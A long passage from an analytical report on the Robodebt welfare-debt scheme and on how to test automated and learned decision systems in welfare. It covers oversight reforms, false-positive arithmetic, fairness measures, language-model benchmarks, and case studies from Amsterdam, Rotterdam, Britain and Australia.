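But officials could keep most of these findings hidden. The scheme ended about two months after the Solicitor-General advised against it, while the government was facing Amato's case in open court. At each of three earlier points, a single document might also have changed the outcome.

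The first was in March 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that if anyone had obtained competent independent legal advice before the proposal reached the committee, the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead without new legislation, and might not have gone ahead at all.

The second was in March 2017, when Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. A DHS lawyer recorded that the case involved no important legal or policy principle and recommended against an appeal. That same month, another official warned that leaving a similar loss uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". By not appealing, DHS kept these rulings out of public view, because the tribunal's first-level hearings and reasons were private, whereas an appeal to its second level would have been public. Carney counts about 210 first-level rulings against Robodebt over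 the life of the scheme, and DHS appealed none of them.

The third was the Ombudsman's report in April 2017, when hundreds of thousands of averaged debts had yet to be raised. DHS had temporarily stopped averaging the income of people who had not finished their reviews, so the method would have been easy to give up then. If the Ombudsman had published the appendix, ministers who wanted to restart averaging would have had to do so despite an official finding that it was unlawful.

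None of this is certain, since the government had kept the scheme going through months of bad press. But a legal finding about the whole method, or an error rate from a random sample, is much harder to dismiss than individual stories.

Culture also explains less about other failures. Officials seem to have apportioned income for years in good faith, and the unlawful jobseeker cancellations began because two groups of staff misunderstood an amendment. A test that compared the software with the Act could have found either problem without anyone having to be brave. Henman may well be right about the main cause of Robodebt, but testing is still worthwhile, and his argument is a reason to take control of the results away from the agency.

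### Arrangements that make results hard to withhold

Some of the arrangements that might have exposed Robodebt are now law. The table combines the royal commission's recommendations with Carney's account of the reforms and the government's report to the anti-corruption commission in February 2026.

| Arrangement | What it might have changed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agency heads and staff must use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman (21.1) | Leaving out the 2014 advice would have breached a specific legal duty | Law, under a 2025 Act |
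| The Ombudsman has wider access to agency records (21.2) | Investigators could have looked for the advice themselves | Law, under the same Act |
| An agency's lawyers oversee its replies, and the Ombudsman logs all contact (21.3, 21.4) | DSS's lawyers, who thought both pieces of advice were relevant, would have had more say | In place, according to the government |
| The Ombudsman can refer matters to the new tribunal, or recommend that an agency do so (21.5) | The tribunal could have considered the method without waiting for a recipient to appeal | In place, according to the government |
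| The tribunal's president tells ministers and agencies about systemic problems | Repeated rulings against averaging would have gone to ministers | Law since 2024 |
| The Administrative Review Council, an expert body that can inquire into such problems, exists again (20.5) | Someone outside DHS could have investigated | Law since 2024 |
| The tribunal can publish important first-level rulings (20.4) | Recipients and their lawyers could have used earlier wins | Law since 2024 |
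| Agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to outside experts (17.1) | Experts could have run invented cases through the averaging formula | No general legal duty |
| Agencies publish their test results | DHS would have had to publish an error rate or admit it had none | No general legal duty |

Direct access to data is probably the most useful of the new powers, because a duty to assist still depends on officials answering honestly. A reviewer who can search the agency's database can choose the sample, so the agency cannot leave out awkward cases. A permanent auditor of automated decisions would benefit just as much from this access, if the government creates one. But a reviewer also has to be willing to publish. The Ombudsman's staff had the right answer in March 2017, and none of the new powers would have forced the office to publish it.

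In December 2024 the tribunal's president, Justice Emilios Kyrou, used its new powers to make the first referral to the Administrative Review Council, about income apportionment. In March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry. An agency that receives a referral from the tribunal has three months to report what it has done, but nobody can make it fix the problem.

The tribunal finalised 4,358 social security cases between October 2024 and June 2025, and by the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, roughly one in 40. Second-level hearings in these cases are no longer public, so public scrutiny depends largely on which rulings the tribunal chooses to publish. The tribunal can refer only problems that it notices, and according to Carney it neither detected nor referred the unlawful jobseeker cancellations.

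The weakest area is publication by agencies. The ministers' statement refers to 56 recommendations, all accepted at least in principle, but the royal commission counted 57. The government rejected the other one, which was to repeal the section of the freedom-of-information law that automatically exempts Cabinet documents. If an agency explains a system only in its Cabinet papers, as DHS largely did, outsiders may still be unable to find out how it works.

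An agency could, without a new law, publish its calculation rules before launch, along with the invented cases and their correct answers, and the pilot results, including the sample size and the number of cases with no usable records. None of this would identify a recipient. An agency should not hide how it calculates a debt just because revealing how it chooses whom to investigate might help people avoid detection.

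### The Deloitte review of jobseeker penalties

Deloitte's 2025 review of the Targeted Compliance Framework went better than PwC's in one important way. DEWR published it, even though it was unfavourable.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, later noticed that the review cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from the *Amato* case. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a language model in preparing the review, and agreed to repay part of its fee. DEWR said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

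The invented references in Deloitte's report are a good reason not to rely on a reviewer's word alone. They do not show that Deloitte was wrong about the software, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman separately established that the department had cancelled payments unlawfully. Deloitte could have published the cases it tested, with personal details removed, along with the expected and actual result for each, so that someone else could repeat the work. Rudge could catch the false references only because DEWR had put the report online, whereas outsiders had no such opportunity to check PwC's 106 pages in 2017.

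## How the tests change when a system learns from data

Anyone who had read Robodebt's formula could have found its main flaw by working through one invented case by hand, such as that of the woman who worked for half the year and got a false debt of $5,233.80. Software applies a written rule the same way to everyone, so her case also shows that the rule will fail for other people with the same pattern of work.

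A learned model has no such formula to read. Its developers supply past cases, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs closely match the past results. A single output proves little, because even a good model is sometimes wrong, and a model that is right about one person may give a different answer for someone nearly identical. The tester therefore has to estimate the model's error rate from a sample, both overall and for each group of people, and repeat the estimates over time.

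| What the tester wants to know | Written rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method follow the law? | Compare each line with the Act | Ask what the agency does with the output, because there are no lines to compare |
| Are the answers right? | One invented case can expose a fault | Compare a random sample with ground truth |
| Who bears the errors? | Often clear from the rule itself | Measure each group separately |
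| Will the same case get the same answer? | Yes | Usually, for a risk score nobody has retrained; often not, for a language model |
| What does a correction affect? | The cases that use the changed lines | Possibly anyone |

A tester who finds a fault in a written rule can usually say whom it affects, which is rarely possible with a large learned model. But a short scorecard fitted to data can also be easy to read, and faults in rule-based software can still go unfixed for years, as they did in the software that penalised jobseekers.

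### Past decisions used as labels

Developers fit a risk score to past cases labelled, for example, "overpaid" or "not overpaid". If the labels are wrong, the model reproduces the mistakes. Suppose an agency had used Robodebt's averaged debts as its examples of overpayment. The model would have been good at predicting who would be billed under averaging, including people who had worked for half a year and reported their income truthfully. It would also have passed the usual test, in which developers compare the model's predictions with the labels on old cases held back from training, because those labels would contain the same mistake.

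Some agencies have much better labels. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, requires each state to draw a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again, collect new evidence and work out the correct benefit. Because the sample is random, the labels don't depend on whom officials already suspected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used these audits to simulate how states might choose cases for a second check before paying.

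Even these records have gaps, because the public version leaves out households that the auditors found ineligible. A model fitted to it therefore has no examples of people who should have received nothing. The records also include facts that only the auditors discovered, so the simulation had to reconstruct what the caseworker would have known at the time. Otherwise, the test would have given the model information that it would never have in use.

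### Proxies and missing groups

A proxy is something a system measures in place of what matters under the law, as when Robodebt used average income in place of actual fortnightly income. Chohlas-Wood's model predicts whether a payment was too high or too low by more than US$56. That is a sensible way to choose files to check, but an agency that treated a high score as a sign of overpayment would accuse some people the state had underpaid. Similarly, a model fitted to past debts doesn't predict fraud, because fraud depends on what the person knew and intended.

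A model's inputs can be proxies too. Frequent changes of address might predict debts in old files because people in insecure housing miss letters. A model that used address changes would flag people who move often for investigation, whether or not they had been overpaid.

Rare groups need their own samples, as in a pilot. If students make up 1 per cent of the test cases, getting every one of them wrong would add at most one percentage point to the model's overall error rate.

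Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, told a Senate committee on AI that you can ask a machine how biased it is and get a true answer, which you can't do with a person. He is partly right, because a tester can run a model on thousands of pairs of invented cases that differ in one detail, which would be impractical with a human officer. But this shows only how the outputs differ. To find out which outputs are wrong, the tester needs cases where the correct answer is known, and the agency may have very few of these for people it has seldom investigated.

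### When few people have been overpaid

A risk model usually produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the agency flags a case. Suppose an agency has overpaid 5 per cent of its 100,000 recipients. At the chosen threshold, the model flags 70 per cent of those people. It also flags 10 per cent of the recipients who were not overpaid, which is its false positive rate.

- The agency has overpaid 5,000 people. The model flags 3,500 of them and misses 1,500.
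- The other 95,000 owe nothing. The model flags 9,500 of them.
- Of the 13,000 people flagged, 9,500 owe nothing, so 73 per cent of the flags are false.

It is easy to assume that a 10 per cent false positive rate means that one flag in ten is wrong. Here nearly three in four are wrong, because people who owe nothing outnumber the others by 19 to 1. If *b* is the share of people the agency has overpaid, *s* the share of them that the model flags, and *f* the false positive rate, then:

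*share of flags that are false = f(1 − b) ÷ (f(1 − b) + sb)*

Two common ways of reporting results would hide this. One is to report overall accuracy. The model is right about 89,000 of the 100,000 people, or 89 per cent, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 95 per cent. The other is to test the model on suspicious files. If half the test cases were overpayments, only one in eight of the same model's flags would be false.

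The model may still be worth using to choose whose records to check. Staff would find about 650 overpayments if they checked 13,000 recipients at random, but 3,500 if they checked the 13,000 the model flags. At an hour and a half per case, the work would occupy about 11 officers for a year. The false flags would take up staff time and intrude somewhat on privacy, which may be tolerable if the agency does most of the work itself and tells people plainly that they are not accused of anything.

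Whether the system is fit to operate also depends on who gets the false flags. Suppose 19,000 of the 95,000 people who owe nothing are casual workers, and the model flags 30 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is still 10 per cent, but casual workers get 5,700 of the 9,500 false flags, despite being a fifth of the group.

Using the same flags to raise debts would be indefensible. The agency would bill 9,500 people who owe nothing. The other 3,500 bills would have no proper basis either, because a score doesn't show in which fortnight the agency overpaid someone, or by how much. The false positive rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.04 per cent to keep false debts to the 1 per cent suggested earlier for a pilot while still finding 70 per cent of the overpayments.

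An agency can go from checking to billing without changing the model. Suppose it writes to everyone flagged and bills those who don't reply. If 58 per cent don't reply, as in one stage of DHS's 2015 pilot, it will send about 5,500 false debts.

*ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (2023), van den Hengel's Centre for Augmented Reasoning press release after the royal commission, points out that Robodebt involved no AI, only human decisions applied at scale. A good risk model might well have helped DHS decide which of its 866,857 mismatches an officer should review, but it would not have supplied the payslips.

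### Choosing the threshold

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same model.

| Threshold | Overpayments found | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,500 of 5,000 | 950 | 39 per cent |
| Middle | 3,500 of 5,000 | 9,500 | 73 per cent |
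| Low | 4,500 of 5,000 | 28,500 | 86 per cent |

The best row depends on how much harm a false flag does, so it cannot be calculated. The official who chooses the row should record the reasons, as with the error limits for a pilot.

Sometimes staffing sets the threshold without anyone consciously choosing it. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, staff start with the highest score and work down until their time runs out. An agency that hired more reviewers would probably find that a larger share of its flags were false, even though the model hadn't changed.

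The invented model is also better than many agencies could expect. In the median state that needed to reduce its errors, the SNAP model scored a case with an error higher than a case without one about 77 per cent of the time. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, such a model would find only about 40 per cent of the errors while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the cases without errors.

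### Testing for drift

A learned model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Employers may move to weekly pay, or a recession may bring in recipients unlike those in the old files. The simplest protection before launch is to test the model on cases later than those used to fit it. Chohlas-Wood fitted the SNAP model to 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 2024, which is a harder and fairer test than one that mixes the three years. But Congress changed SNAP's work requirements and its rules for immigrants in 2025, so a state would need newer results before relying on the model now.

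After launch, the weekly audits need to include people the model did not flag. In the example, about 1.7 per cent of unflagged people have been overpaid, so a random sample of 300 should contain about five overpayments. If it contained 15, the model would probably have got worse. An agency that checks only flagged cases can't detect this. When it builds a new model, it will also have labels only for people the old model selected.

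Retraining on recent cases may correct drift, but it creates a new system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explains that further training can also change a model's predictions for older cases. The tester should rerun a fixed set of old cases after each retraining and examine every result that changed, including those for groups the retraining was not meant to affect.

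### How well language models know benefit rules

An agency might use a language model to answer recipients' questions, advise staff or apply the rules to a case. Models did poorly in early tests of such work. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), models questioned users to work out which of several overlapping benefits they could get. GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 on a measure lowered by both missed entitlements and wrong approvals. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) concluded that tax returns still needed conventional calculation software.

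Models have improved a lot since then. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino asked successive models about SNAP's limits on savings. Early answers would have misled people in 37 states and Washington, DC. By 2025, newer models named the 13 states that still had a limit.

The most useful current scores come from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a set of 459 questions about SNAP. The tested model can search the web and ask follow-up questions, while a second model plays the recipient. A third model grades the answer against about seven criteria per question, which policy experts have checked. As of 12 October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.9 per cent. Because the score counts the criteria met, an answer can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that causes someone to lose their benefit.

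Small differences between models' scores mean little because, in Vals AI's own check, the grading model matched the experts on only 80.6 per cent of 124 criteria. It was more often too strict than too lenient. Only six of the questions concerned overpayments or fraud, so the scores provide almost no evidence about how models would handle the kind of decision Robodebt made.

Across the models in the original study, the average score rose from 28.2 per cent for a single reply without web search to 52.7 per cent when the model could also request missing facts. An agency that gave a model a fixed form would be using it in conditions closer to the single-reply test.

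Average scores can also hide where a model fails. Researchers at Columbia DAPLab tested models on filing US tax returns and found that the stronger ones made most of their remaining errors on a few topics. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. A tester should therefore invent several cases for every provision the system will apply, and report the results for each one separately.

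Having a person review the model's output doesn't remove its errors. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles charities 45 hard questions each about SNAP. Without help, they got 49 per cent right. Those who saw suggestions that were 96 to 100 per cent accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. But on the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

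The caseworkers also rejected good advice. With suggestions that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate, they got 73 per cent right, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They were advisers covering many programmes rather than officials deciding claims, so specialists might do better. An agency still needs to test the model and its staff together, because it can't work out either one's accuracy from the other's.

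### Answers that change, and invented reasons

A risk score normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same data. Language models often don't, and may respond differently to a change of wording that makes no legal difference. The Open Data Institute tested chatbots on questions about British government services and reported high levels of inconsistency. If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of runs on a given set of facts, and ten people share those facts, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a wrong decision while others get a right one.

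A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on cases governed by rules with exceptions to exceptions, including 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 right. When they reran the seven cases it had failed ten times each, it was wrong all 70 times, so taking the most common answer would not have helped. They then rewrote the instructions to address this type of mistake. The model wrongly refused four applicants instead of seven, but it also wrongly approved 20, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

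A month later, Simpson and colleagues retested Opus 4.6 under the same model name with the original instructions, and it gave 67 right answers out of 68. It had failed the seven cases every time in March, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and no new version had been announced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 right answers to 60, which could easily be chance. They could not retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

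They sell a rules engine that competes with this use of language models, and none of the results in their paper concerns welfare. By April, three of the models they tested also got all 74 insurance cases right, so the argument from accuracy is getting weaker. The argument from instability is harder to answer, because a tribunal may review a decision two years after the agency made it, when nobody can run the model that produced it.

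A newer version does not necessarily do better either. On Vals AI's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6 per cent, six points below Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6 per cent, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

Language models can also generate fluent reasons that did not affect the answer. That is dangerous in a debt notice, since recipients can only dispute the reasons they are given. A tester can check for this by changing the fact the explanation relies on. If the stated reason for a debt is that a job lasted until June, the tester changes the end date to November and reruns the case. If the debt stays the same, the explanation was false.

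An agency that uses a language model therefore needs some extra tests:

1. Run every test case many times, with the questions reworded and the documents in a different order. Report how many cases ever get a wrong answer as well as the average.
2. Require the supplier to keep a fixed version available, and record the version, settings, instructions and full output for each decision.
3. Rerun a standard set of cases every day, and stop issuing decisions if the results change by more than an agreed amount.
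4. Keep some test cases secret. Publishing them helps outsiders check a written rule, but a supplier may train its next model on published answers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, in *SNAP scenarios*, released 500 of their questions and held back 270 for this reason. An outside auditor could hold the secret ones.

### Using a model to draft rules or find mistakes

An agency can avoid much of this by having a language model write explicit rules, which people check and ordinary software then applies. The model's variability matters only while it is drafting. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments in which researchers had models turn policy for SNAP and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, into plain summaries, structured outlines or working code. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), each model wrote code for an insurance policy's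 coverage rules five times, and the researchers tested every version on sample claims.

For a welfare payment, the procedure might be:

1. Have two or more models draft the rules separately from the Act, naming the section that permits each line.
2. Compare the drafts. Where they differ, the Act may be ambiguous or one of the models may have misread it, and a lawyer decides which.
3. Have someone who has not seen the drafts write invented cases and work out the answers by hand.
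4. Run the cases, correct the rules, and have a lawyer approve every line before anyone freezes the code.

Agreement between the drafts doesn't prove them right, since models with similar training may share a misreading. Perfect execution also guarantees very little. Simpson and colleagues' engine got all 225 of their cases right, but they judged it against the same rules it was running, and Robodebt's software would have passed that test too. The agency does gain a rule that a lawyer can read and a tester can show to be wrong with a single case.

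The approach also works only for facts already in usable form. If a language model reads the payslips, it may record $400 as $4,000, and the software will then correctly calculate a debt from the wrong figure. The tester has to check a sample of the model's readings separately against the payslips.

A language model could instead flag possible mistakes for staff, for example a wage in the system that doesn't match the payslip on file. An officer can check a specific discrepancy in minutes, so a false alarm wastes little time. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, getting a state's errors below a federal limit cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with risk scores and flags combined. This result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on real files, including that the model catches 80 per cent of the mistakes visible in the documents. The model would catch almost none of the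 income that people never reported.

### Legal authority, evidence and stopping

None of these techniques changes what an agency must prove. An official could not lawfully bill people because they resembled past debtors, so software can't either. Carney mentions proposals for a right to a "well-calibrated" decision. A score is well calibrated if, among people given a 90 per cent chance of having been overpaid, about 90 per cent have been. Calibration is a good property, but an agency that billed everyone in that group would still send a false debt to about one person in ten, and would have no evidence of how much the other nine owed.

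The evidence still has to come from pay records for the fortnights in question, and a missing reply doesn't count as evidence. The weekly audit of 30 debts and its stop rule can stay as they are, because the audit compares finished debts with pay records, whatever kind of software proposed the debts.

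## What tests of learned models in welfare have found

Most of the useful evidence on learned models in welfare comes from four systems. Amsterdam tested a model on real applicants and dropped it. Rotterdam used one for four years without checking it for bias. Britain still uses a model to check requests for benefit advances, and Australia is preparing to replace the score it has used to sort unemployed people since 1998.

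### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, which its staff had done by hand. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, be right more often, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model could not reject anyone by itself. But investigators could demand a flagged applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home, so a false flag could be distressing. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by investigative journalists who tested the model with the city's help.

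The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, none of which was gender or ethnic background. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. City staff had been biased too, but they had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seem to have wrongly investigated Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones.

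The developers then changed how much each past case influenced the model. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. In tests of the new version, almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged.

From June to August 2023 the city used this version to screen every new application. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In November the city announced it would shelve the project. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register lists three impact assessments for the model,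 including one on data protection, but only the live pilot showed that the model didn't work.

The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half of the cases used to build the model were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had been flagging only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because three months of applications in one city contain few wrong flags for any one group.

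The model screened every application in the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the model with its staff. It could have avoided this flaw by sending a random half of the applications to staff. Even so, Amsterdam ran a trial and stopped when the result was bad, which DHS never did with Robodebt.

### Why the city could not make every error rate equal

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the city's first model. They do not agree on which group it treated worse.

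| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6 per cent | 53.0 per cent |
| Share of flags that were false | 39.6 per cent | 33.3 per cent |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7 per cent | 17.7 per cent |
| False positive rate | 25.9 per cent | 43.9 per cent |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be false, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

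The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. That difference makes it impossible for an imperfect model to be equal on everything. In the notation of the previous section, *b* is the share of people worth flagging, *s* the share of them that the model flags, and *f* the false positive rate. If *d* is the share of flags that are false, then:

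*f = s × b ÷ (1 − b) × d ÷ (1 − d)*

If the city had made *s* and *d* the same for both groups, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 1.7 times the rate for Dutch applicants, purely because *b* was higher.

When Amsterdam reweighted old cases, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants shrank, but the gap in the share of false flags grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, also grew. Reweighting adds no new information, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in saying that narrowing the gap on one measure will always widen it on another.

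The value of *b* is doubtful because it depends on officials' judgement of who was worth investigating, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If officials were quicker to suspect foreigners, some of the apparent difference between the groups came from errors in the labels. Checking this would require investigating a random sample of applicants from each group.

Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists, giving them its code and technical documents before the live pilot. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing personal files, so it later ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

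### Rotterdam's risk score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on their risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used freedom of information laws to get the code, the training data and the model. As *Rotterdam risk score* recounts, they found that the scores appeared to discriminate by gender and by skill in Dutch, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

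Before launching its system, Rotterdam could have compared the model's scores for invented people who differed in one detail. But the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias either.

Access to the model alone does not show how many people Rotterdam investigated for no reason, because that depends on what the investigators found.

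### The British model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance if they need money before their first payment. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a learned model to score these requests. An official reviews the ones it rates as high risk and decides whether to pay. The DWP trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. It may therefore flag the kinds of people earlier officials suspected.

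The main results are in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion that year.

In the test, the DWP sends officials a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones, which gives it a way to find fraud that the model missed. It doesn't tell officials the score or that the model sent the case, so they have no score to defer to.

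Officials confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in the high-risk requests as in a random sample of all requests. (The DWP writes that it mixed high-risk and low-risk requests in the sample "in equal proportions". This must mean that it took the same fraction of each, because with a half-and-half mixture the ratio could never exceed 2.)

With a ratio of 2.9, the model is much better than chance, but most of its flags could still be wrong. More than half would be right only if over 17 per cent of all requests were fraudulent. The DWP estimated that fraud and error made up at most £60 million, or 7.5 per cent, of the value of the advances it paid. That estimate leaves out requests that officials refused, so the comparison is rough, but most flags are probably false. The DWP did not publish the share of flags that were false.

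A false flag usually does little harm. The median delay was one day for people whom the model flagged and an official approved. But this figure leaves out anyone whom an official wrongly refused, and the DWP counts every refusal as a correct flag. A refusal does not automatically end a person's main claim, and they can apply again.

The financial benefit also looks small. The model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) estimates that all of the DWP's counter-fraud work saved about £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, so the model contributed roughly 0.1 per cent of the savings.

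### Who gets the false flags in Britain

For each group, the DWP published how often the model flagged the group's requests and how often those flags were correct, both as ratios to a comparison group. It did not publish false positive rates. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often the model wrongly flagged each group's requests, assuming that 20 per cent of flags in the comparison group were correct.

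| Group | Comparison group | Flagged | Flags correct | Wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

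The 20 per cent is a guess, but the worst results don't depend on it. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of the comparison group, and was right about them less often. It must therefore have wrongly flagged them at least 2.8 times as often. (The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.)

The DWP accepted that the model worked less well than expected for some age groups and for foreign nationals, and promised to retrain it. The department called the result for couples "good" because the model flagged them less often than single people and was also right about them less often. This is a weak standard, because the model may have wrongly flagged both groups at the same rate even though officials confirmed fraud in couples' requests only about a fifth as often as in single people's.

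The DWP also could not test for bias by race, sex or disability, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that Amnesty International told MPs the DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The DWP had data on nationality but treated it as an unprotected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

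The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, reported in August that it was satisfied, based on classified evidence, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged foreign nationals more than twice as often. Although Amsterdam's model had no input for ethnic background, its first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities far more often.

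None of these results was public when the model went live. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published its first detailed fairness analysis in July 2025, more than three years later. Before that, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had to use freedom of information law to get an 11-page internal analysis. That analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The DWP (2026) has since written to parliament's Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September.

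Of these four systems, the advances model comes closest to having passed a proper test and stayed in use. It clearly beats random selection, officials review the cases it flags without seeing the score, and most mistakes delay people by a day. Its results for older people and foreigners would still be a good reason to pause it until the DWP has retrained it and published new figures.

### Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument

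The Job Seeker Classification Instrument (JSCI) scores how likely people who claim unemployment benefits are to leave income support within 12 months, based on their answers to questions about themselves. It is not a tool for detecting fraud. Its score is central to deciding whether a person gets an online service or help from a provider, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Genesis and context for this inquiry*.

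Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven compared 11 profiling systems from different countries in *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (2019). They classed Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument (JSCI) as a logistic regression, a simple learned model that raises or lowers a total with each answer and then converts the total into a probability. They listed an accuracy of 67 per cent for the Flemish system and 80 to 85 per cent for the Austrian one, but had no figure for Australia, Italy, Sweden or the United States.

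In research published in 2013, Britain's DWP tried a version of the JSCI on 1,085 unemployed people and followed them for a year, during which 91 became long-term unemployed. The 30 per cent of people with the highest-risk scores included 64 of those 91, more than twice the 27 or so expected from random selection. But the high-risk group also included 262 people who did not become long-term unemployed, about four for every one who did, and Britain decided not to use the score.

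The current Australian version may do better or worse than this. But *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, a review of the field, also concludes that these models are only modestly more accurate than a lottery and misclassify many people.

The JSCI also depends on what people are willing to tell a government agency. Someone who doesn't mention a mental illness looks easier to employ, and may be sent to an online service when they need help from a person. The employment minister acknowledged that some jobseekers withhold such facts because they don't feel comfortable sharing them (Rishworth, in *National Press Club, Canberra*).

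In May 2026 the government announced a new assessment, which will replace the JSCI, according to HCAMag's *Australia's broken jobs system gets its biggest shake-up in decades*. The minister's complaint was not about accuracy. Rishworth, in *National Press Club address, Canberra*, argued that the current process can't identify what is keeping someone out of work. Even a perfect prediction that a person will still be on benefits in a year wouldn't show whether they need training or childcare. (She also described the system as relying solely on the JSCI, which overlooks the separate assessments that health professionals carry out for some people.)

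The budget includes $27.5 million over four years to develop and trial the replacement, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Questions and Answers*. When asked whether it would use AI, Rishworth said the design was unfinished but humans would be involved. The department could begin by publishing how well the JSCI has predicted outcomes for each group of jobseekers, because without those figures nobody will be able to tell whether the new assessment is better.

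### Comparisons with caseworkers

A model can do better than random selection and still do worse than the staff it replaces. Junquera and Kern (2024) knew of only two studies that directly compared a statistical model for jobseekers with the rules or caseworkers a country was using.

Desiere and colleagues describe two older trials. In one, in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers estimated how long new jobseekers would be unemployed, and a randomly chosen half also saw a model's prediction. The model was right in about 60 per cent of cases and did better than the caseworkers, who tended to underestimate how long people would be out of work. However, the researchers had data on each person for at most 150 days, so they had to estimate the longer spells. Switzerland never adopted the model nationally.

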